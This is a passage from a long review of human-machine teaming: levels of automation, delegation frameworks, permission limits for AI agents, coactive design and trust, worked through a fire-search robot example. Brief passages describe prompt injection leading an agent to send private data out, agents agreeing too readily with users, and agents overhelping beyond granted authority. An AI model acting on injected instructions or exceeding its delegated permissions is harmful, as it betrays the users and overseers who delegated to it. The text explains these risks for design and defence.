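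Comparisons of the two approaches have generally favoured the adaptable one. Calhoun's 2021 review, which the National Academies summarise, found that it lowered workload and improved task performance, and that users preferred to set the level themselves, although there were few studies. One likely reason is that people can prepare for a change they have chosen. The workload result is a little surprising, because changing the level is itself a task. The adaptable approach can also fail because an operator who badly needs help may be too busy to ask for it.

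Some researchers have recommended letting the operator set the level of automation in some situations and the machine set it in others. The machine should have the initiative in cases like the F-16's, where a pilot who has blacked out cannot choose a level. The search robot's operator could set the level in ordinary work, with one adaptive rule agreed beforehand. For example, the robot could return to the entrance if it loses contact for a minute.

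### The dispute over levels

Some specialists want to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force advised the US Defense Department to stop debating how to define them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up that advice in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) and added their own objections.

Bradshaw and colleagues mainly object that levels do not form a proper scale. A machine can have little self-sufficiency and a lot of self-directedness, as when a robot that often gets lost is allowed to go anywhere. They call this over-trust, and they call the opposite case, a capable machine given little freedom, under-reliance. Neither machine is simply "more autonomous" than the other. A mission also consists of many functions that run at once, and people and machines may share each one differently, so no single level fits the whole vehicle.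 Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels encourage designers to think a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the rest of the work, and that levels offer little help with teamwork.

Kaber and Endsley each published a reply in 2018. According to the National Academies, they made four points:

- Levels give a definite meaning to "semi-autonomous" by showing how people and machines can share a particular function.
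- They allow researchers to study systematically how automation affects workload, awareness and performance.
- They can change over time. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, likewise describes the level for a given task as something that shifts with need.
- Designers have to decide how much to automate, whatever they call the decision.

These replies deal fairly well with the criticism that levels are rigid, and giving each function its own level answers much of the criticism that one number is too crude. But the replies do not show that levels predict how well people will perform, and Jamieson and Skraaning challenged Kaber on this point in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

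A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others combined 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation had predictable effects. Only four of those experiments included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the five studies, worsened in another and showed no relationship in the other three. They accept that the degree of automation may predict performance on simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but see little evidence that it does so for complex work.

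Five experiments cannot prove that levels have no effect in complex work, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the ranking method behind the comparison. But anyone who wants to use levels to design a cockpit or control room needs evidence that they work there, which these experiments do not provide.

Industry experience with levels of automation is mixed. A 2013 report on flight-path management, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, found that several airlines had started with a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off in different combinations that have no single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Carmakers, however, have adopted the levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, although these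 leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

Kaber's lead paper acknowledges some objections to levels of automation, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber proposes describing each level in more detail, including how it affects people's performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would make the predictions more accurate.

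Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, gives levels of automation a smaller role. Designers would use them early on to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then turn to other methods such as Coactive Design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. This is reasonable, because an operator who knows that a search robot is at level 6 has useful information about what will happen if nobody answers the robot, but can't tell from the level whether it will find anyone.

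### Calling a play

Playbook, a system that Christopher Miller and others developed for controlling uncrewed aircraft, has people delegate by choosing a task rather than a level of automation. It is named after an American football team's book of prepared moves. A play is a named template that combines a goal with a limited range of ways to achieve it. The person calls the play and may add constraints, and the machine works out the rest.

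Delegation works only if the person and the machine break tasks into the same subtasks. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) sets out this requirement and presents a prototype for planning drone missions. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor flies close to a target and photographs it. The play consists of getting an aircraft into the air, flying to the target, taking the picture and finishing the flight. Flying to the target is further divided into a series of waypoints. An operator can call the whole play, order one stage at a time or enter each waypoint by hand, depending on how much control the situation needs.

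The fire department could write a similar play for its search robot, called "Clear corridor". One use of it might go like this:

1. The operator selects the play and marks the second-floor corridor on the tablet. With no further instruction, the robot could search the corridor in any way that fits the play.
2. The operator adds three constraints: start at the east end, stay out of the stairwell and be back in ten minutes.
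3. The robot's planning software expands the play into driving to the corridor, searching six rooms, reporting on each and returning. It chooses the order of the rooms, the route and the time to spend at each doorway.
4. The software finds that only five rooms fit into ten minutes and tells the operator, who drops the storeroom.
5. The robot carries out the plan. It interrupts the operator only for something unexpected, such as a closed door.

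The operator can call the play in seconds, and each constraint adds a little more time. Steering the robot through six rooms by hand would keep the operator busy until the robot finished.

A play says what the machine should do, but the operator must also settle how much it may decide alone. Miller proposes seven degrees of authority, which can differ between the subtasks of one play:

| Authority | What the machine may do | Example in "Clear corridor" |
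|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Steer round furniture |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report it | Photograph each room |
| Override | Act unless the person steps in | Choose the order of the rooms |
| Approval | Propose a plan and act once the person agrees | Push open a closed door |
| Recommend | Propose a plan and leave the decision to the person | Suggest a room for the searcher to check |
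| Monitor | Comment on the person's own plan | Warn that the searcher's route is getting hot |
| None | Nothing | Order firefighters out of the building |

A person who delegates a task also delegates resources for doing it. Miller compares an assistant who may spend $5,000 on a business trip with one who must ask about anything over $100. Both have the same task, but the first has more freedom in how to do it. The robot's resources might be its battery, the ten minutes it has and a second robot it may call for help.

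Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that explicit instructions also make it easier to judge a machine fairly. If the robot skips a room included in its instructions, the operator can ask whether it misunderstood them or was unable to follow them. Without clear instructions, the operator would first have to work out what the robot should have done. The plan also helps determine which updates justify interrupting the operator. Miller gives the example of a supervising anaesthetist who reviews the initial plans, receives periodic updates and is interrupted only for significant deviations.

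Short instructions depend on shared rules and priorities that nobody states, which Miller calls a "backplane". A football captain, for example, does not have to tell the players to leave their guns at home. Machines have little of this common sense, so designers have to supply it in pieces, such as by making a drone fly home when it loses its control signal. For the instruction "Clear corridor", the backplane would include the requirement to keep exits clear.

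Studies have found that Playbook reduces workload. According to the National Academies, it does so even in unpredictable conditions and in conditions the plays were not designed for. They also report promising work on one operator controlling several drones. Their review does not give the size of the workload reductions, so it is hard to tell how many more robots an operator could control as a result. The National Academies also caution that an operator who queues up several tasks and turns to something else may be less aware of what is going on and fail to notice when a task needs attention. They called for research on this problem and noted in 2022 that nobody had yet combined plays with advanced deep-learning systems.

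### Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory

Playbook assumes that a supervisor gives an order and a subordinate receives it. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone defined delegation more broadly in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They say an agent (a person or a machine) delegates to another when it needs or wants the other's action and includes that action in its own plan.

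This definition allows delegation without an order. In weak delegation, the second agent does not know that anyone is counting on it. The searcher may notice that the robot is working along the left side of a corridor and search only the right side, without telling the robot or its operator. In strong delegation, the first agent makes a request and the second accepts it. In an intermediate case, the first agent causes the behaviour it wants without any agreement, as when a firefighter props a door open so that the robot will turn into a room.

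Weak delegation is risky because, if the operator calls the robot away, neither the operator nor the robot has any reason to warn the searcher, and the left side of the corridor goes unsearched. Permissions and approval screens do not help because nobody has issued an order for them to govern.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish types of delegation by how fully the task is specified. Closed delegation spells out the action, such as "drive to room 4 and take a thermal picture". Open delegation states a result, such as "find anyone on this floor", and leaves the method to the agent. A more open task leaves more for the agent to work out, and its idea of helping can differ more from what the delegator had in mind.

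The theory therefore describes several kinds of help. Literal help is exactly what the delegator asked for. Overhelp goes beyond the request to serve the delegator's larger plan, as when the robot searches room 5 after finishing room 4. Critical help achieves the requested result by a different method, as when the robot looks through an interior window because the door is too hot. A good colleague gives both overhelp and critical help, but must understand the delegator's purpose and have permission for the change. An agent that overhelps without that permission exceeds its authority.

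### Google DeepMind's framework

Software agents that hand work to one another have renewed interest in these questions. In February 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which covers both people and AI systems as those who delegate tasks and those who receive them. It draws on research into human organisations to propose how to build delegation systems, but does not report tests of one.

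The framework describes a task by its complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource needs, constraints, verifiability and reversibility, and by how much sensitive context it involves and how subjective its measure of success is. Verifiability and reversibility matter most in deciding how much to hand over.

Verifiability describes how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. If checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, the delegator doesn't need to trust the machine. If checking is hard, the delegator needs either a trustworthy machine or expensive supervision. For example, an operator can confirm a search robot's report that a room is occupied by seeing a person in the picture, but someone may have to go into a room to be sure it is empty.

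Reversibility is how far a task's effects can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one or deleting a database may not be. Pushing open a closed door in a burning building can feed the fire with air, and closing it again will not return the room to its earlier state. The framework also uses reversibility to decide what should happen after a failure. The system can automatically hand a reversible task to another machine, but it should stop or refer the problem to a person if the task is irreversible and critical.

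When a result is too hard to verify, the framework would split the task into smaller ones until each has a practical check, an approach called "contract-first decomposition". For example, "search room 4" might become "photograph room 4 from each corner", which the operator can check at a glance. However, splitting a task can replace the question that matters with one that is easier to answer. Four good photographs would show that the robot covered the room but could still miss a child under a desk.

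*Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the idea of an authority gradient from the study of human organisations. The term comes from aviation and means a gap in rank, experience or ability large enough to stop people from communicating properly. A senior person may leave out instructions that seem obvious, and a junior one may not dare to object. AI systems can have a similar fault because their training often inclines them to agree with users and follow orders. Yet the paper also recommends "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks. Stricter control is sensible for these tasks, but if it also discourages objections, it removes a safeguard where mistakes are hardest to repair.

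A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and the system complies with any instruction inside it. Unquestioning compliance is more dangerous in a chain of agents because each one can pass on a slight misunderstanding. If an operator tells a planning program to "clear the east wing", meaning search it, the program might read this as an order to evacuate and send the robot to guide people out instead of looking for them. The framework would have agents stop and ask when an order is permissible but ambiguous. It is difficult to decide how often they should ask, since an operator who has to answer questions constantly saves little work by delegating.

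Span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor can manage. The framework applies this concept to AI as the number of agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. It gives no general figure because the number depends on the task, but a rough limit is easy to calculate for a particular case. If each search robot sends a report every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to check one, six robots take up all the operator's time. The safe number is lower because reports arrive unevenly and the operator has other things to do.

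### Limiting what a machine may do

An order can state the limits of a machine's authority, but something has to enforce them. For software agents, an authorization system does this by checking whether a user or program may perform an action on a resource. Many services use a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token that lists what it may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that OAuth suits AI agents poorly because the token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while agents meet new situations and pass work to other agents.

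Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose to record delegations as links in a network of people, agents and resources, and to consult the network each time an agent makes a request. A delegation can carry several kinds of limit:

- **Scope** restricts the agent to some of the actions or resources open to the delegator, such as editing proposals but not budgets.
- **A condition** must hold for the delegation to count. An employee might let an agent read email only inside the company network.
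- **Time** sets a start or an expiry.
- **Depth** limits how often agents may pass the authority on. At depth 0 the agent cannot delegate further, and at depth 1 it can hand the task to one more agent, which must do the work itself.

In their worked example, a user named Bob may view a folder of engineering documents and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent also has an active session in the engineering department's area, to which the folder belongs. For any folder, let S be the set of agents with an active session in its area, and let D be the set that a chain of valid delegations connects to a person who may view it. The agents that may view the folder are those in both sets:

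permitted agents = S ∩ D

Bob's agent is in both D and S, so it can open the documents. After an hour the delegation expires, the agent drops out of D, and its next request fails without anyone revoking the delegation. If someone ends the agent's session first, it drops out of S and its next request also fails. Bob's own access does not change. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding these rules to an existing system preserves the permissions people already have.

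The fire department could apply the same limits to its robot. The robot might be allowed to access the building's second-floor cameras (scope) for 30 minutes (time) while the fire alarm is active (condition), and to share the feed with one drone that cannot share it further (depth).

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes similar controls. An agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. Low-stakes, reversible work could run on standing permissions, while high-stakes work would need permission for each task, sometimes from a person. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions throughout the delegation chain.

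Limits on an agent's permissions are most useful when the agent misbehaves. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read, and the agent may then try to send private data elsewhere. The limits prevent it from sending data it has no permission to access, but they don't prevent it from doing permitted tasks badly.

They also depend on people to define them sensibly. Ibrahim and Li let each field define which scopes are narrower than others, so the fire department would have to decide whether permission to search a room includes permission to open its door. People must also keep the network up to date, because the robot keeps its access to the cameras until someone records that the alarm has ended.

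### Working out whether to delegate

Even a well-limited delegation may not be worth making. Suppose a room contains one victim, and each way of searching it carries a loss, in arbitrary units, that combines time, air and danger. Sending a person carries a loss of 10 and a 2 per cent chance of missing the victim. Sending the robot carries a loss of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of a miss. Checking the robot's report adds a loss of 4 but catches four misses in five, which reduces the chance of a miss to 1 per cent. The expected total loss for each option is the loss from the search and any check, plus the chance of a miss multiplied by the loss from a miss.

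| Option | If a miss costs 200 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person searches | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Robot searches | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Robot searches, then someone checks | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

Without a check, the department should delegate if a miss costs 200 but not if it costs 1,000. The two options break even when a miss costs 300, because the robot's saving of 9 then equals the cost of its extra misses (0.03 × 300). With the check, delegation is the best option in both columns.

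Verifiability affects this calculation by determining what a check costs and how many misses it catches. If a miss costs 1,000 and a check costs 4, the check has to catch more than half of the robot's misses before delegation beats a human search. Reversibility affects the cost of a miss. A miss is permanent if the building is about to collapse, but if a second crew will search every room a few minutes later, it causes a delay and may cost 200 or less.

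This calculation assumes someone is in the room, but most rooms in a burning office are probably empty. If one room in ten holds a victim, the expected penalty for misses falls to a tenth. With a penalty of 1,000 per miss, the total becomes 12 for the person and 6 for the robot, whether or not the robot is checked. The unchecked robot, which was the worst option, is now tied for the best. The department therefore needs to know how likely rooms are to be occupied as well as how well the robot searches, and it should treat a bedroom at night differently from an office at night.

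The miss rates are uncertain too. With a victim in the room and a penalty of 200 for a miss, the unchecked robot beats the person only if its miss rate is below 6.5 per cent. If the figure of 5 per cent came from 5 misses in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 11 per cent, so a hundred trials would not be enough to settle the decision.

Checks can be weaker than the figure of four in five suggests, because it may come from trials in which the checker had a clear view. A checker who looks at the same thermal image that misled the robot may also miss the person behind the hot pipe. People may also check less carefully after the robot has been right many times.

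The sum does not count false alarms, which send a searcher into an empty room, or the time it takes to brief the robot and negotiate a plan. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls these delegation overhead and suggests that for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks they can exceed the value of delegating. For example, a firefighter already standing in a doorway should look inside rather than send the robot.

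The weight given to a miss is also a moral judgement that no trial can measure. Both 200 and 1,000 express the worth of a human life relative to a firefighter's time and danger, and someone in the department has to choose that number before doing the calculation. The calculation also treats a death as the same loss whether a person or a robot missed the victim, although the victim's family and a court may see a difference.

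## What coordination requires of a machine teammate

A play specifies what a search robot should do, and permissions limit what it may do, but neither prevents the robot and a human searcher from reaching the same narrow doorway at the same moment. To avoid that, they have to adjust to each other as they work.

### Joint activity and the basic compact

Researchers call this kind of work joint activity, an extended series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the others do. Herbert Clark, whose work on language introduced the idea, contrasted a musical solo with a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in a duet the pianist must also listen, keep time with the other player and recover if either gets lost.

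*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* calls the agreement behind joint activity a "basic compact". The parties agree, often without saying so, to support coordination and prevent it from breaking down. They commit to aligning their goals to some degree and to working together to maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

The compact can require people to put off something they want. A searcher who would rather press on may have to wait at the stairs until the robot has finished the corridor. It also requires anyone who intends to drop out to tell the others. Drivers have a similar compact about the rules of the road. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will be less predictable than usual.

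Common ground requires more than sending a message. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use "grounding" for the work people do to establish that a listener has understood, and observe that it differs between face-to-face conversation and letters. During one army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a member of staff to make sure they had noticed it. The display could not show who had seen the event. A search robot's map has the same limitation unless the operator can tap to acknowledge a report.

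A machine can also drop out of the team's work without warning. If a robot's radio fails, it cannot report the fault the way it could report a jammed wheel. One remedy is for the robot to send a regular "still working" signal, so that the operator knows something is wrong when the signal stops.

### The ten challenges

In 2004 Gary Klein and others listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set out a design method based partly on that list. The challenges fall into five groups, and the language-model agents of 2026 meet some much better than others.

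| What the machine must do | Challenges | Language-model agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the team | Enter the basic compact, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively | Partly |
| Understand its partners | Model their intentions and actions, interpret their signals | Better in text than in a physical setting |
| Make itself understood | Be predictable, reveal its status and intentions | Status more than predictability |
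| Accept direction | Be directable | Largely |
| Spend effort carefully | Help to manage attention, control the cost of coordination | Least settled |

Klein and others thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the compacts people make. They thought agents might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language-model agents now handle language better than that forecast suggested. A user can stop one in the middle of a task, ask what it plans to do and change the goal in ordinary words. Taking instructions this way also makes these agents vulnerable to prompt injection.

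Google DeepMind's delegation framework describes a tendency to agree that makes it harder for these agents to negotiate goals. The framework also leaves open how often agents should stop to ask about ambiguous orders. That question concerns managing attention and controlling costs, so the last row of the table is the least settled.

A machine can become less predictable as it becomes more capable. An agent that invents a new way around each obstacle is harder to anticipate than one that follows a fixed routine, even if every choice is sensible. The agent can help by describing its plan clearly, but it may not follow that plan. In a burning building, it would also have to interpret nonverbal signals, such as a pause on the radio or a searcher dropping to a crouch.

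### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Coactive Design is meant to specify what engineers should build, which a list of challenges does not do. Bradshaw, a critic of levels of automation, co-wrote it.

Johnson and colleagues define capacity as everything an agent needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a can of soda needs to know where the refrigerator is and how to open it, and needs enough battery to get there and back. If it lacks any required capacity in a given situation, it is dependent, so a robot that is usually independent can become dependent when its battery is low.

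They define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are required, or "hard", because the work cannot go ahead without help. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", because each party could manage alone but would do better with help. "Watch your step" and "I'm running late" are both examples of soft support. If the robot cannot climb stairs, it has a hard dependency on a firefighter to carry it up. If it passes a blocked exit and warns the searcher, who might have found the blockage anyway, the support is soft.

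Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence. This is an impression from experience, which they did not measure. It identifies a common gap in design, because an engineer who considers only what the robot cannot do will never think of the blocked exit.

Meeting one dependency can create another. In their example, a blind person gets a guide dog for help with navigation and then needs a way to control where the dog leads. This second need lasts only as long as the person needs the dog. A searcher who cannot see through smoke benefits from a robot with a thermal camera, but then somebody has to direct the robot to the right rooms and keep its radio link working. Designers who count only the first dependency will underestimate the work that a new machine adds.

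### Observable, predictable and directable

Coactive Design has three requirements for managing these relationships, and all of them run in both directions:

- Observability means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's status and of what each knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The robot must show that its battery is low, and must also be able to detect that the searcher has turned back.
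- Predictability means that each partner acts consistently enough for the others to plan around it, and takes their likely actions into account in its own plans.
- Directability means that partners can influence each other. Orders count, but so do suggestions and warnings, so a robot that reports a hot door is directing the searcher.

A 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, cited by Johnson and colleagues, shows what happens when people cannot fully observe, understand or direct a robot. A team of scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. They could not watch it carry out their commands, which made problems hard to diagnose, and they were unsure why it made certain decisions. Only the robot could perform some actions, so the scientists had no authority over those.

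Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen, because more is not always better. A tablet that displayed every sensor reading would make the robot fully observable but bury the one reading that mattered. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) includes all three properties among ten themes drawn from published research, and treats directing a person's attention as a separate theme. The separation makes sense, because the brigade commander still had to make a call even though the display was observable. McDermott and colleagues also found that developers rarely use the published guidance when they design operational systems.

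### An interdependence analysis of opening a door

The main tool of Coactive Design is the interdependence analysis table. The designer divides a task into steps, lists the capacities each step needs, and rates every team member on each one. A member doing the work is rated as fully capable, capable but not fully reliable, partly capable, or incapable. A member in support is rated as able to save time, able to improve reliability, essential to the performer, or unable to help.

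Below is a small version for the search robot, with the operator in support, as it pushes open a door that has no latch.

| Step | Can the robot do it? | Can the operator assist? | Interface that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the door | Yes, but smoke sometimes misleads it | Yes, by making it more reliable | An outline of the door that the operator can drag into place |
| Drive up to it | Yes | Yes, by pointing out a quicker route | A planned route that the operator can redraw |
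| Judge whether opening it is safe | In part: it measures heat but has no record of where the crew is | Yes, and the robot needs the help | The door's temperature, with a question that the robot waits for the operator to answer |
| Push, adjusting the force as the door swings | Yes | No, because the radio delay is too long | None, so engineers must make the push reliable by itself |
| Check that the gap is wide enough | No | Yes, and the operator must do it | A live picture of the doorway |

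The third and fifth steps are hard dependencies. If the radio fails, the robot can still find the door and drive to it, but should not open it. A designer who had only rated the robot as able to open doors could have missed this rule. Engineering effort should go into the fourth step, because nobody can correct a bad push.

Designers also have to consider other ways of dividing the work. The operator could steer by remote control while the robot warned of obstacles, or the searcher could judge the door by touch. After choosing an arrangement, designers build the interface and check how it has changed the rest of the work. For example, automating all five steps as one command would remove the operator's chance to look at the gap, which the robot cannot check itself.

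The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes how an operator lined up a virtual door with the real one in the robot's camera image, then clicked on it to send the robot through. Errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement made the virtual door drift away from the real one, and the operator had to line it up again. The drift was useful because it made the robot's error visible.

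### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The institute, known as IHMC, employed several of the authors of *Coactive Design* and used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013. DARPA ran this contest in simulation as the first stage of a competition to develop robots for disaster response. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each remotely operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot, in three tasks:

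- walk across mud, hills and debris;
- pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve;
- get into a vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out.

Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes and up to four points for each attempt. To encourage autonomous solutions, DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data. IHMC accepted the penalty for extra data so that its operator could stay involved.

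IHMC came first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 34. It scored all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving. It was not the fastest team and did not send the least data. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's, so fewer falls do not explain its lead over the runner-up.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the result to flexibility and recovery, and their best evidence comes from the hose task. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it automatically. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. Letting the operator preview each step was not enough either, because any failure meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat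 or skip a step.

In the contest, the team ran 50 scripts over five hose attempts, and half of the scripts needed no intervention. Eight scripts failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach the position. For the other 1 per cent, the operator controlled individual joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five attempts.

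These details are better evidence for the method than the ranking is, because they connect particular design choices to particular recoveries. The ranking also reflects many other factors. Other teams had human operators too. *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning* (Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2014), a paper from MIT, describes the robots at the next stage, the December 2013 Trials, as aided by a remote operator. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) also had a very good walking controller, which kept the robot balanced without human help. Its operators practised on specially built courses with steeper hills and stickier mud, and had to qualify again whenever the software changed. IHMC itself likened the contest to a sporting event. No other team with the same robot software and practice used a different design method,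 so nobody can say how much of the 13-point gap between first and second place was due to Coactive Design.

IHMC then finished second in both the Trials and the 2015 Finals, using a physical Atlas each time. Its robot fell twice on the first day of the Finals, once because the team had not realised that a step down between cinder blocks needed different walking settings. On the second day it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

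A separate study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), gives the general approach some support. It compared teams' performance with the ways their operators and robots interacted. Better results were associated with a combination of features, including a balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's, and displays that merged data from several sensors and viewpoints. This is a correlation, so stronger teams may also have built better interfaces. The findings support designing around both partners, which a team could do without using Coactive Design.

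### What a machine should show its partners

Observability does not specify what the operator's screen should show. The situation-awareness-based model of agent transparency, which Jessie Chen and others developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this information into three levels. The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness, which are a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

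| Level | What the machine shows | Example from the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, status and plan | "Going to room 4, then room 5" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on it | "Skipping room 3 because the floor is too hot" |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | "Back in six minutes if the corridor stays clear" |

The first two levels make the robot observable and the third makes it predictable, but none of them makes it directable. If an operator sees that the robot is skipping room 3 and knows a child sleeps there, the operator also needs a way to send it in.

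Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, ran a controlled experiment on what happens when people get almost none of this information. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software partner. The pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each could see blocks only in the room it was in. The software made no mistakes in its tasks but reported only when it had finished one.

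Every student played under four conditions. In the first, the student directed each small action, such as entering a room or picking up a block. In the second, one command covered several actions. In the third, the student could tell the software to find or deliver a colour, and it chose where to search. In the fourth, the student told it once to achieve the goal, and it decided everything else.

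As the software became more autonomous, students found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow and anticipate. Both trends were statistically significant. Coordination suffered most in the fourth condition, where the software blocked the student's way into a room far more often than in the others. That condition also accounted for nearly all the time that partners wasted by both holding blocks of the same colour. Pairs lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in the fourth condition. Fifteen students judged that the third condition produced the best team, and four chose the fourth.

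The effect on overall performance is much less certain. Average completion times improved up to the third condition and then worsened, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 20 of the 24 students (83 per cent) were fastest in one of the three less autonomous conditions. But if the condition made no difference, each of the four would be fastest for about a quarter of the students, so about 18 students would still be fastest in one of those three.

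The experiment therefore supports only the claim that giving a machine more freedom without more communication causes coordination errors. It does not test the transparency model, because no version of the software showed its plans or reasons. A fifth condition, in which the fully autonomous software also displayed the colour it was fetching, might have removed most of the duplicated work. Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, note that other researchers have varied transparency directly to measure its effect on teams, but few have studied how to maintain it. They propose that transparency is harder to achieve in a complex environment. If so, displays designed in a quiet laboratory may not provide enough transparency at a fire.

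### When a more independent machine is better

Every signal, check and question takes time and attention, and limiting this effort is one of the ten challenges. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to check the robot's outline of a door, and the robot loses 60 seconds backing out and trying again if the outline is misplaced. If the check catches every error, it saves time on average when the robot misplaces more than one outline in 12. If the operator is busy and the robot has to wait 20 seconds for the check, it saves time only when the robot misplaces more than one in three. A robot that is right nine times in ten should therefore ask an attentive operator for a check but go ahead when the operator is busy, provided a mistake would only waste time.

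Independence is also better where help would arrive too late. With a half-second delay, an IHMC operator could do little to keep a humanoid on its feet, so the team worked hard to make the robot balance by itself. Independence also suits routine work. The operator left the robot largely alone on flat, open ground and became more involved on difficult terrain, without having to switch control modes.

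The Delft experiment probably understates the value of a machine's independence, because the students had nothing to do except play the game. An operator supervising three other robots might accept a few blocked doorways in return for a machine that needs only one command. Practice also makes coordination easier, because partners who have worked together need fewer messages. A machine lacks this advantage when it works with a stranger.

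A machine can be more autonomous and still let its operator see and correct what it intends to do. After the Finals, IHMC gave Atlas more autonomy in tasks such as picking balls up off the floor, but still had the robot show its current intent. An operator who saw a misplaced footstep could pause the robot, move the footstep and let the robot continue from where it had stopped.

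## How trust in a machine forms, and how it is measured and modelled

An operator can correct a robot's planned footsteps only while watching them, but an operator with other work will sometimes look away. Lee and See argued in 2004 that when people cannot fully understand a machine, trust guides choices such as whether to keep watching it.

Lee and See wanted trust to be well calibrated rather than as high as possible. Suppose the search robot judges 95 per cent of rooms correctly in light smoke and 60 per cent in thick smoke, and the two conditions are equally common. A searcher who expects it to be right 78 per cent of the time everywhere is correct on average, but trusts it too little in light smoke and too much in thick smoke. They therefore also wanted trust to have resolution, meaning that it changes with the machine's capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular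 functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole.

They named three things trust can rest on: a machine's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had. The searcher may trust the robot because it has found people before, because the searcher is familiar with how thermal cameras work, or because the department bought it to protect crews. Knowing the process helps most in new conditions. A searcher who understands that the camera detects heat can work out that a hot pipe might hide a person, even if the robot has never made that mistake.

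### Capability, predictability and integrity

Researchers have divided trust in several ways. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* describes an older scheme, tested on automation by Muir, in which trust develops in stages from predictability to dependability and then to faith. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of robots for older people, separates performance-based trust (how well a robot does a task) from relation-based trust (accepting it as a social partner).

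For search and rescue, Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model by Lewis and Marsh with three parts:

- Capability is whether the robot can do the job, such as detecting a person through smoke.
- Predictability is whether it behaves as its partners expect.
- Integrity is whether it keeps to the team's goals and values.

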